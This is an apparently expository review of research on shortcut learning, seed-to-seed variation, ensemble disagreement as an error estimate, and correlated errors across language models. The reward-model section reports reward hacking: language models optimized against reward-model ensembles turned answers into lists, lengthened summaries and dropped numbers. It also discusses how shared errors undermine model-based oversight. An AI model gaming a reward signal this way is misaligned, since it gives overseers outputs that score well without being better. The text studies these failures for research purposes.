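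| Feature the first network uses | Other feature that also fits the labels | Ordinary second run | Second run trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | None | Agrees | Agrees |
| Lung | Token | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Token | Lung, which is learnable | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Token | Lung, but too hard to learn | Agrees | Agrees |

An ordinary second run agrees with the first in every case, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Under pressure, the second run agrees only when the data offer no learnable alternative. Suppose the lung is learnable in 90% of the cases where the first network uses the token, and the token is learnable in 60% of the cases where the first network uses the lung. The second run then agrees under pressure with probability 0.4 if the first network uses the lung and 0.1 if it uses the token, a ratio of 4 to 1 in favor of the lung.

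Agreement that survives the test is therefore better evidence, but it cannot rule out a shortcut when the sound alternative is too hard to learn. Paren's networks with 8,000 examples show that even a perfect feature can be too hard to learn. Disagreement is harder to interpret because a network that uses the lung also fails the test if a token was available. In the example, disagreement favors the token by only 1.5 to 1.

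### Limits of forced disagreement

The unlabelled inputs must contain cases in which the features conflict. If every token in them appears beside a diseased lung, a network cannot disagree by switching from one feature to the other. The proportion of these cases also matters. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the digit and the photograph conflicted in the unlabelled images. D-BAT worked best when they always conflicted, because a network that disagrees on every image is then right on every image. DivDis worked best when they conflicted half of the time, as statistically independent answers would. At other rates of conflict, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. A developer with unlabelled scans from a new hospital usually won't know how often the shortcut fails in them.

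Unlabelled inputs that look different from the training data can also reduce accuracy. When Pagliardini and colleagues used photographs of frogs, cats and other subjects as the unlabelled data for the car-and-truck task, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. They warn that a badly chosen unlabelled set can introduce a new shortcut. If the second network can easily distinguish unlabelled inputs from training inputs, it can match the first network's predictions on the training inputs and contradict them on the unlabelled ones without learning a new feature.

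Disagreement alone does not lead to sound features, because networks can disagree in many ways that are all wrong. Benoit and colleagues proved that almost twice as many networks as there are test inputs can all fit the training data, with every pair agreeing on at most half of the test inputs, without any of them doing better than guessing. In their experiments, using more than two networks did not meaningfully improve results. The choice of architecture and pretraining mattered much more, and the second-best choice was up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the best.

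They also built a dataset in which a multilayer network and a ResNet-18 preferred different shortcuts. Using the same training data, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the multilayer network and 56.7% with the ResNet when given one set of unlabelled images, and 55.4% and 77.0% when given another. Changing the architecture might have exposed the shortcuts in this dataset, but not in the images of digits and photographs.

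Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, extended D-BAT to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They had no separate set of conflicting inputs, so they trained the networks to disagree on training images that were hard for the ensemble to classify. To save computing time, they compared one random pair of networks at each step and trained only the last two layers.

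An ordinary ensemble of five networks gave an average of 1.05 different answers per validation image. One diversified ensemble gave 5.00, so its networks all gave different answers on practically every image. At most one of five different answers can be right, so these networks were right at most about 20% of the time on average. Their disagreement helped to detect corrupted images, but it was not evidence that each network had found a useful feature.

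Averaging the outputs of a diversified ensemble improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs. The diversified ensemble scored 43.0% with five networks and 50.6% with fifty, compared with 39.9% and 38.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Rubinstein and colleagues' own versions of D-BAT and DivDis, which used separate unlabelled images, scored 37.8% and 36.3% with five networks, both lower than the ordinary ensemble.

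## Experiments that repeat training with new random seeds

The experiments above mostly changed the data, the architecture or the training method. A simpler experiment keeps all three fixed and changes only the seed, so any difference between the runs comes from chance.

Most of the models in these experiments were trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a large, general collection of data, and fine-tuning is a shorter stage that then adapts the model to one task. Each stage has its own seed, and researchers often change only the fine-tuning seed because pretraining takes a lot of computation.

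### A world of 5,175 cities

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed. The training text describes geometric relations between 5,175 cities on a flat map. Each city appears only as a code, such as p_6400, and never with its coordinates. A typical line gives the distance between two cities. To predict such lines well, a model has to learn roughly where the cities lie.

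Fine-tuning then taught the models a new task, giving the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. Yang and Park tested the models on more examples of this kind and on examples that mixed the two groups.

The final pretraining losses, which measure prediction error, were all within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, the median accuracy on familiar cases was 0.89, but accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Models whose pretraining text never related the two groups reached at most 0.20, and 216 of the 278 runs scored about 0.20 or lower.

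Pretraining loss did little to identify the runs that generalized best. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 best, and chance would give about 1.5. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs, starting each from the point where it first reached the same loss as the others, and accuracy on new combinations still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

A run could score well because of its starting weights or its data order. Yang and Park paired the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data order from each run and pretrained every combination. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights. Good results seem to depend on the combination, although Yang and Park trained each one only once.

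### Copying a model's representations or its answers

Each layer of a transformer turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called an internal representation. In these models, the fifth layer's representations of the cities form a kind of map, which looks very different from one seed to the next.

To test whether the map matters, Yang and Park gave some models the true coordinates of each city throughout training. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they paired each city with another city's coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the models needed the right map and not just a consistent label for each city.

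They then tried to transplant a map from one of the best runs, the teacher, into poor runs. Each recipient trained further on ordinary pretraining text, with a penalty for differing from the teacher's fifth layer:

‖h₅(recipient) − h₅(teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the list of numbers the fifth layer produces. The penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. For comparison, other copies of the recipients learned to match the teacher's predictions instead of its representations on the same text. The table gives accuracy on new combinations. The third recipient's pretraining text never related the two groups of cities.

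| Training of the recipient | Poor run A | Poor run B | Run that never saw the groups related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's predictions | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's representations | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying the teacher's predictions made the recipients agree with it more. For the two poor runs, the share of text positions where the recipient and the teacher had the same top prediction rose from 81% to 83–84%, and for the third recipient it rose from 76% to 81%. But none of the recipients gained any of the teacher's ability on new combinations. Someone who measured only agreement on familiar text would have concluded that the recipients had become more like the teacher.

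Accuracy on familiar cases can be more informative if a developer limits how much fine-tuning changes the representations. Under ordinary fine-tuning, runs with poor maps reshaped them to fit the familiar cases. When Yang and Park penalized rapid changes to the map, accuracy on familiar cases spread out to range from 0.10 to 0.86, and it better predicted accuracy on new combinations.

### How far the city results carry over

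The city world is artificial, the models are tiny, and the main results concern a single fine-tuning task. Even the best run was wrong on half of the new combinations. The transplants also recovered much less ability than the true coordinates did. Yang and Park could not identify which property of a map makes it good, and simple measures of its geometry barely correlated with the results.

They repeated the transplant in Pythia, a family of language models with ten public versions at each of several sizes, pretrained with different seeds. The models learned facts about invented people, such as which city someone lives in and which country the city is in, and then had to name the person's country. The worst 160-million-parameter version was right 22% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 40% with representations copied from a stronger version. Keeping the weak version close to its own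 original representations gave 26%. Copying the stronger version's predictions raised agreement to between 92% and 96% but hardly improved the answers.

Larger models may differ less from seed to seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models' next-word probabilities, using five seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the runs became less alike as they started to use context, even though every run was improving. The larger models later grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had begun. On rare words, the runs ended further apart than they had started, so agreement on common words is a poor guide to agreement on rare ones.

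*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three-billion-parameter models trained with three different seeds. Their scores on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points. But these are only averages, and the 278 city models also looked alike until someone tested them on new combinations.

### One hundred copies of BERT

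In the best-known study of this kind, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer changed between runs.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar data. Two runs gave the same label on 93.1% of the examples on average, compared with about 72% if their errors had been independent. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526 (5.4%). With independent errors, the share that all runs got wrong would have been practically zero. Some of the 526 examples probably have incorrect labels, which retraining with a new seed could not fix.

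McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of answering "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the shortcut gives the answer "implies". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy averaged 19% and ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, which had learned to rely on the shortcut to very different degrees. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs that used sentence structure and the runs that mostly ignored word order lay in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

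The random seed made almost no difference on passive sentences. Every run was right on at least 99% of pairs like "The author was thanked by the judge" and "The judge thanked the author", where the first sentence implies the second. But the runs answered "implies" almost every time, so none was right on more than 4% of pairs like "The author was thanked by the judge" and "The author thanked the judge", where that answer is wrong. Their near-unanimous correct answers on the first kind of pair were therefore no evidence that they had learned what the passive means.

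When a second fine-tuning run gives the same answer as the first, it can also add little evidence that the answer is correct. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the runs averaged 85.1% accuracy. Two runs gave the same answer on 94.8% of the questions and were both right on 82.4%, so a shared answer was right 87.0% of the time. If the runs' errors had been independent, a shared answer would have been right 97% of the time.

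Differences between seeds can also be partly noise from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was in true accuracy. This kind of noise is far too small to explain the range from 0% to 66% on the swapped sentences.

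### Separating the two seeds

McCoy and colleagues used a single pretrained BERT, so their experiment could not show what a new pretraining seed would change. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of a larger BERT and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. In one test, they measured how closely each model's links between professions and gender matched American employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the underlying task of judging how similar two sentences are.

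To compare the two seeds, they calculated an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining runs with the variation among fine-tunings of the same run. If each pretraining run has n fine-tunings, the share of the variance that comes from the pretraining seed is roughly:

(F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

Yang and Park report this share for their city models. The shares in the other rows come from applying the formula to the F statistics from D'Amour and colleagues, and they are rough because there were only five pretraining seeds.

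| Study | What varied between runs | Pretraining seeds × fine-tuning seeds | Share from the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Park | New combinations, runs chosen to cover the full range | 7 × 14 | 90% |
| Yang and Park | New combinations, runs chosen at random | 43 × 10 | 74% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Accuracy on text with spelling errors | 5 × 20 | 55% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Gender links in sentence similarity | 5 × 20 | 30% |
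| D'Amour and colleagues | Gender links in interpreting pronouns | 5 × 20 | 26% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Accuracy on the word-overlap test from McCoy's team | 5 × 20 | 16% |

Which seed matters more varies from case to case. A developer who changes only the fine-tuning seed will miss the variation in the last column, which on some tasks is most of the total.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in image models. Fifty networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds all had an accuracy of about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Two of them disagreed on 16% of ordinary test photographs and on 51% of photographs of objects in unusual settings. Ten networks that differed only in their fine-tuning seed and were trained to detect eye disease in diabetic patients also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

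### Reward models and the answers they overrate

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers use these scores to choose between answers or to train the language model to give higher-scoring ones. Both methods favor answers with unusually high scores, so they tend to pick answers that the reward model overrates.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies of T5, another Google language model, at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's answers. The third used labels for whether one text follows from another, to check whether news summaries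 were accurate.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for assistant answers and 91.3% for the third task, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

The reward models differed more when they had to pick the best of many answers. In one test, a language model wrote 64 summaries of each post and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. At the largest size, the reward model gave the summaries it picked an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a typical summary. The table shows how other reward models of that size scored the same summaries.

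| | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for another model's favorite of 64 summaries | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Same favorite among 64 summaries | 43% | 26% |
| Average score for another model's favorite of 32 assistant answers | 2.10 | 1.96 |
| Same favorite among 32 assistant answers | 47% | 35% |

Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often than those with different seeds, and gave higher scores to each other's top-ranked answers. They were no more accurate, so the extra agreement probably came from shared mistakes. A developer who checked one reward model against another with the same pretraining seed would overestimate the quality of the chosen answers.

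Eisenstein and colleagues found that selecting a language model's outputs with five reward models worked better than with one, especially if the five had different pretraining seeds. They measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an unselected one from the language model. The rate was 85.3% with one reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90.0% with five that had different seeds. For assistant answers, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it might share some of the smaller models' mistakes. When Google's PaLM 2 judged the outputs instead, different pretraining seeds still had an advantage for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for assistant answers.

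Different pretraining seeds did not remove every fault. When the team trained language models to get high scores from an ensemble of five reward models pretrained with different seeds, about half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Three of the five reward models produced the same result when used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post, although people had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. With every member of the ensemble, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

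Some of the ensembles lowered an answer's score when their members disagreed about it, but this does not help when all five members overrate the same answer. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model's answers far from the examples the reward models learned from, where the reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Even these pretraining runs differed from one another slightly more than runs that only reorder their data, because none of them trained on the whole collection of web text and each saw a different sample of it.

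### What fine-tuned models keep from pretraining

Later studies have compared different pretrained models instead of different seeds. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently depending on whether a medical risk is expressed as a survival rate or a death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds each. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Models that share pretraining may therefore keep many shared tendencies even when they are fine-tuned on different data.

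Reward models show the same pattern. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the model built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The difference was already present in the pretrained models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favor text written by the model they were built on, even when the reward models are grouped by the source of their training data.

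Gemma and Llama differ in data and design as well as seed, so these results do not isolate the effect of the seed. But they show what an ensemble misses when all its members start from one pretrained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten "independently trained" reward models that all used the same frozen copy of Gemma. Training adjusted only 20,480 parameters in total across the ten, while Gemma itself has about two billion. Comparing the ten could reveal random variation in the final layer, but they all shared any bias in the frozen part.

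### Luck and recurring faults

Some faults arise because the wrong feature helps predict the labels in the training data, as the hospital cue did in the X-ray study. D'Amour and colleagues mention the ink marks that surgeons often draw around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A network gets a better test score if it uses the ink, so a network retrained with a new seed should use it too. If the training procedure is underspecified instead, new seeds can lead to different solutions, as they did with the maps of cities and the swapped sentences.

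How many seeds it takes to discover this depends on how rare the other solutions are. If a share q of runs finds a different solution, the probability that at least one of n runs finds it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Among the city models, 22% did better on new combinations than models that had never seen the two groups related. Ten runs would include at least one such model about 92% of the time. Only three of the 278 runs reached an accuracy of 0.40, and ten runs would include at least one that accurate about 10% of the time. The developer would need about 276 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. The developer would also need to test the runs on new combinations, because the good and bad runs looked much the same on familiar cases.

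If a fault appears in every run, q is zero and more seeds don't help. The BERT runs' failure on passives is close to this case. A developer with only those 100 runs, and no test that reversed the roles in passive sentences, would have seen almost perfect agreement and accuracy on passives.

McCoy and colleagues suggest making runs more consistent by using training data that cover more kinds of sentence or models with a stronger inductive bias. Broader data could remove the shortcut by including passive sentences on which it fails. A stronger inductive bias would make the runs agree more whether or not the solution it favored was sound.

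## Using disagreement between runs to estimate error

Comparing BERT runs with different seeds could not reveal their failure on passives, because every run shared it. But on several standard image datasets, the share of unlabelled inputs on which two trained networks disagree nearly equals the share that each gets wrong. A developer could then estimate a network's error without labelling any new data, by training it twice and measuring how often the two runs disagree.

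### How close the match is

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained two identical models on separate parts of a training set and compared their answers on test data. If each model is wrong on 20% of the inputs, they could disagree on between 0% (the same wrong answers) and 40% (no mistakes in common). In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate of a single model, which is 20% in this example. This approximate match held for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for older methods called kernel machines, and for decision trees on 92 small classification tasks, and it held even when the models were inaccurate.

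In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) gave both runs the same training data and changed only the seed. They tested several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The error was typically only 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement, although one would expect runs that share training data to disagree much less. Disagreement also tracked the small differences in error that came from changing a network's width, depth or training settings.

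The match is worse in some of the seed experiments described earlier:

| Models | What differed between runs | Average error | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (Jiang and colleagues) | Starting weights and training images | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| The same | Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| The same | Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| ImageNet networks (D'Amour and colleagues) | Seed | 24.1% | 16% |
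| BERT on sentence pairs (McCoy and colleagues) | Fine-tuning seed | about 16% | 6.9% |
| RoBERTa-large on BoolQ (Zhou and colleagues) | Fine-tuning seed | 14.9% | 5.2% |

For both language models, disagreement between runs was less than half the true error. Incorrect labels may explain part of the gap. The language model runs also started from a shared pretrained model, whereas the ResNets in the table were trained from scratch.

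### Why the two rates can be equal

Take all the scans on which a share s of the runs answer "pneumonia". Suppose that a share s of these patients really have pneumonia. An ensemble for which this holds at every value of s is calibrated. A randomly chosen run can be wrong in two ways. It can answer "healthy" for a sick patient, with probability s(1−s), or "pneumonia" for a healthy one, with the same probability. Two randomly chosen runs disagree if the first answers "pneumonia" and the second "healthy", or the reverse, and each of these also has probability s(1−s). The expected error and the expected disagreement are therefore both:

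2s(1−s)

If 80% of the runs in a calibrated two-class ensemble answer "pneumonia", the expected disagreement between two runs and the expected error of a single run are both 32%. Averaging over all values of s, the share of runs that give this answer, shows that the two rates are equal for the whole test set. Jiang and colleagues proved this for any number of classes, and for a weaker kind of calibration that only has to hold on average across classes. They did not explain why ensembles are so often calibrated, but later researchers have looked for the reason in the features that different runs learn.

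The equality holds for groups of scans, not for each scan. In the example, a run has a 20% chance of being wrong about each sick patient and an 80% chance of being wrong about each healthy one, but two runs disagree 32% of the time about either. Nakkiran and Bansal found that the error and disagreement rates do not match on every input. This counts against a simpler explanation they considered, in which every run is right on easy inputs and guesses at random on hard ones, because the two rates would then match on every input.

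If the true share of sick patients in the group is t instead of s, then:

error − disagreement = (2s − 1)(s − t)

Suppose 80% of the runs answer "pneumonia" but only 60% of the patients have it. A randomly chosen run is then wrong 44% of the time, while two randomly chosen runs disagree 32% of the time. Disagreement underestimates error whenever the majority answer is right less often than its share of the votes.

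Even if two runs disagree exactly as often as each one errs, they are not like independent witnesses. Suppose each run is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and they disagree on 10%. Then both are wrong on 5% and both are right on 85%, so half of each run's mistakes are shared. When they agree, the odds that their answer is correct are 17 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for a single run. Independent runs with the same error rate would disagree on 18% of the questions, and when they agreed, the odds would be 81 to 1.

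### When every run uses the same shortcut

When all runs agree, s is 0 or 1, and calibration requires every such unanimous answer to be correct. Someone comparing the runs wants to find out whether they are.

Suppose all ten pneumonia networks detect the metal token perfectly and ignore the lungs. They give the same answer on every scan, so their disagreement is always zero. Their error is the share of scans on which the token is misleading, which might be 1% at the original hospital. It would be 50% at a hospital where technicians put tokens beside a random half of the patients, and 100% at one where they put tokens beside every healthy patient and no one else. The small networks that shared a noisy feature in the experiments by Shah and colleagues came close to this case.

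These cases do not contradict the theorem, since the ensembles are not calibrated. Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between expected error and expected disagreement never exceeds a measure of calibration error. But Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that computing this measure requires labels. Developers can therefore check calibration on new data only if they have labels for it, and with those labels they could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the objection.

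An ensemble calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated on other data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10 test images. It was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds photographs of the same kinds of objects from ImageNet. The guarantee is therefore weakest on unfamiliar data and high-disagreement inputs, where developers most need it. Kirsch and Gal still found an almost linear relationship between error and disagreement, which suggests that the pattern is real but calibration does not fully explain it.

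Jiang and colleagues had some success using disagreement to estimate error on unfamiliar data. They trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three of the twelve combinations, but identifying those three required labels.

### Agreement on the line

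A later method allows agreement and accuracy to differ, as long as they change in the same way when the data change. It builds on an earlier finding that, for many datasets, models' accuracy on shifted data lies on a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on familiar data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of networks then lies on nearly the same line:

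Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which rescales percentages so that the points fit a line better. The second equation needs no labels, so a developer can measure how often many pairs of networks agree on each kind of data, fit a and b, and put them into the first equation.

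For example, the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs that imitates CIFAR-10, has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network that is 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, this line predicts 81.4% accuracy on the new photographs. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks of many architectures. On satellite images from new places and times, a refined version of the method was off by 1.3 percentage points on average, while using agreement itself as the accuracy estimate was off by 9.0. The method did worse on tissue slides from a new hospital (5.5 points) and on wildlife pictures from new cameras (5.0 points). In both cases the agreement points were widely scattered, so a developer could have seen the problem without labels. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the two lines had different slopes. Nobody has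 proved that the slopes must match for neural networks.

The check for scattered points can miss a fault that the runs share. If runs keep agreeing on shifted data while their accuracy falls, the agreement points can form a straight line that is too high. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports this in fine-tuned models. When runs built on one pretrained image model differed only in the order of their data, agreement was still strongly linear, but the estimated accuracies on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by 37% of their true values. Giving each run's final layer new random starting weights reduced this error to 15%. For the GPT-2 and OPT families of language models, the same change reduced the error on questions about Amazon reviews from 10% to 6%.

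Mixing language models with different pretraining also worked. An ensemble that included fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 estimated accuracy with an error of about 2% to 6% on four shifted question-answering datasets, compared with 23% to 27% for raw agreement. But the method was unreliable for pretrained models not fine-tuned for the task, and the study did not estimate accuracy on long written answers. These language models are old and small by the standards of 2026.

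*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, was less encouraging. It tested ten ways of predicting performance without labels, including agreement-on-the-line, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions such as added noise, which earlier papers had mainly used. But they generally failed on natural changes such as new backgrounds, camera locations or groups of people, and a move to a new hospital is a change of this kind.

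### Searching for the strongest disagreement

Two ordinary runs may agree because training leads both to the same feature. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead look for the classifier that would make a network look worst. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new, unlabelled ones, much as D-BAT does to find new features. The bound on the network's error is:

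error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + (disagreement with the critic on new data − disagreement with the critic on familiar data) + sampling allowance

Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of familiar scans, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar scans and 30% of new ones. The bound is then 33% plus the allowance. With 10,000 scans of each kind and 99% confidence, the allowance is about 3.4 points.

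The bound is valid if the network's error rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that this condition nearly restates the conclusion, so the bound's usefulness depends on how often the condition holds. They argue that a simple critic can usually find at least as much disagreement as the true labels would produce, because nobody chose the true labels to make the network fail.

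This handles the token better than retraining does. If the network also encodes the state of the lung, a critic can use that and expose the conflict. But the critic only adds a simple final layer to what the network has already computed, so if the network discarded all information about the lung, the critic may find too little disagreement and the bound may be too low.

On eleven image benchmarks, the most cautious version of the bound was never below the true error, but it exceeded it by 28 points on average. A tighter version was off by 15 points on average and was at least as high as the true error in 99% of cases. That share fell to 75% for networks trained to represent familiar and new data similarly, because such training removes the differences that a critic would use. Four earlier estimators predicted at least the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. An estimate of the error itself,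 rather than an upper bound, should be too low about half the time, so these were clearly too optimistic.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues found a flaw in this search (*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, 2025). Training cannot maximize disagreement directly, so it uses a smoother substitute. They proved that with more than two classes, a critic can optimize the substitute perfectly and still fail to maximize disagreement, which can make the bound too low. Their corrected version found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. At very high confidence levels, the bounds from both versions still failed more often than they should have.

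### From average error to one answer

An accurate estimate of how many answers are wrong does not show which ones are wrong. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated reviewers who could check only 10% of an ensemble's decisions. Reviewers caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors when they checked the inputs with the most disagreement than when they checked the inputs on which the averaged prediction was least certain. Ambiguity in an input pushed every simulated model in the same direction, so the models could be wrong together without disagreeing much. In one setting, the shortfall grew from 13 points with three models to 57 points with fifty. The simulations used no trained networks, but confident mistakes that every model shares would be hard to find with either ranking.

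*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes measuring how improbable one language model's answer is according to a second model. This is meant to catch wrong answers that the first model gives with confidence, but it fails when the second model makes the same mistake.

A hospital with unlabelled scans could therefore use these methods to estimate how often the ten networks are wrong there, if it has good reason to think that the condition its chosen method requires (calibration, matching lines, or a strong enough critic) holds. A low estimate would be a reason to expect most of their diagnoses to be correct. But even a perfect estimate of their average error would not show which feature the networks used when all ten agree about one patient.

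## Surveys of how far language models share errors

Checking models' answers against an answer key can reveal mistakes that all of them make, which comparing the models with each other would miss. Public tests have keys for thousands of questions, and the organizers often publish every model's answer to each question. Researchers have used these records to count how often language models from different companies make the same mistakes.

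### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the team counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. This excludes agreement that arises only because both models are right.

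| Leaderboard | Same wrong option, average pair | If models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

In all the model pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on Helm, the two models chose the same option more often than chance when both were wrong. One Helm pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

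The team then estimated how much similarities between two models raise the rate at which their wrong answers match. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised it by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, but accuracy had a larger effect. If two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13.5 points more often on Helm, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face.

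Random choice is a weak baseline, because test writers try to make the wrong options tempting. Suppose that on one question, 80% of mistaken models choose the same wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two models that err independently would then give the same wrong answer 66% of the time, which is more than the Helm average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options may be closer to correct than others and that more accurate models may prefer them.

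### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions, including those that both models get right. Accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), compares the agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

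CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled an option from its own probabilities. For one question this is the sum of p₁(o) · p₂(o) over the options o, and CAPA uses the average over all questions. If two models split their probabilities 51–49 and 49–51 between two options, their observed agreement is about 50%, whereas comparing only their top answers would give zero.

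For chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let k be the number of options. Two independent models would agree with probability:

a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different options.

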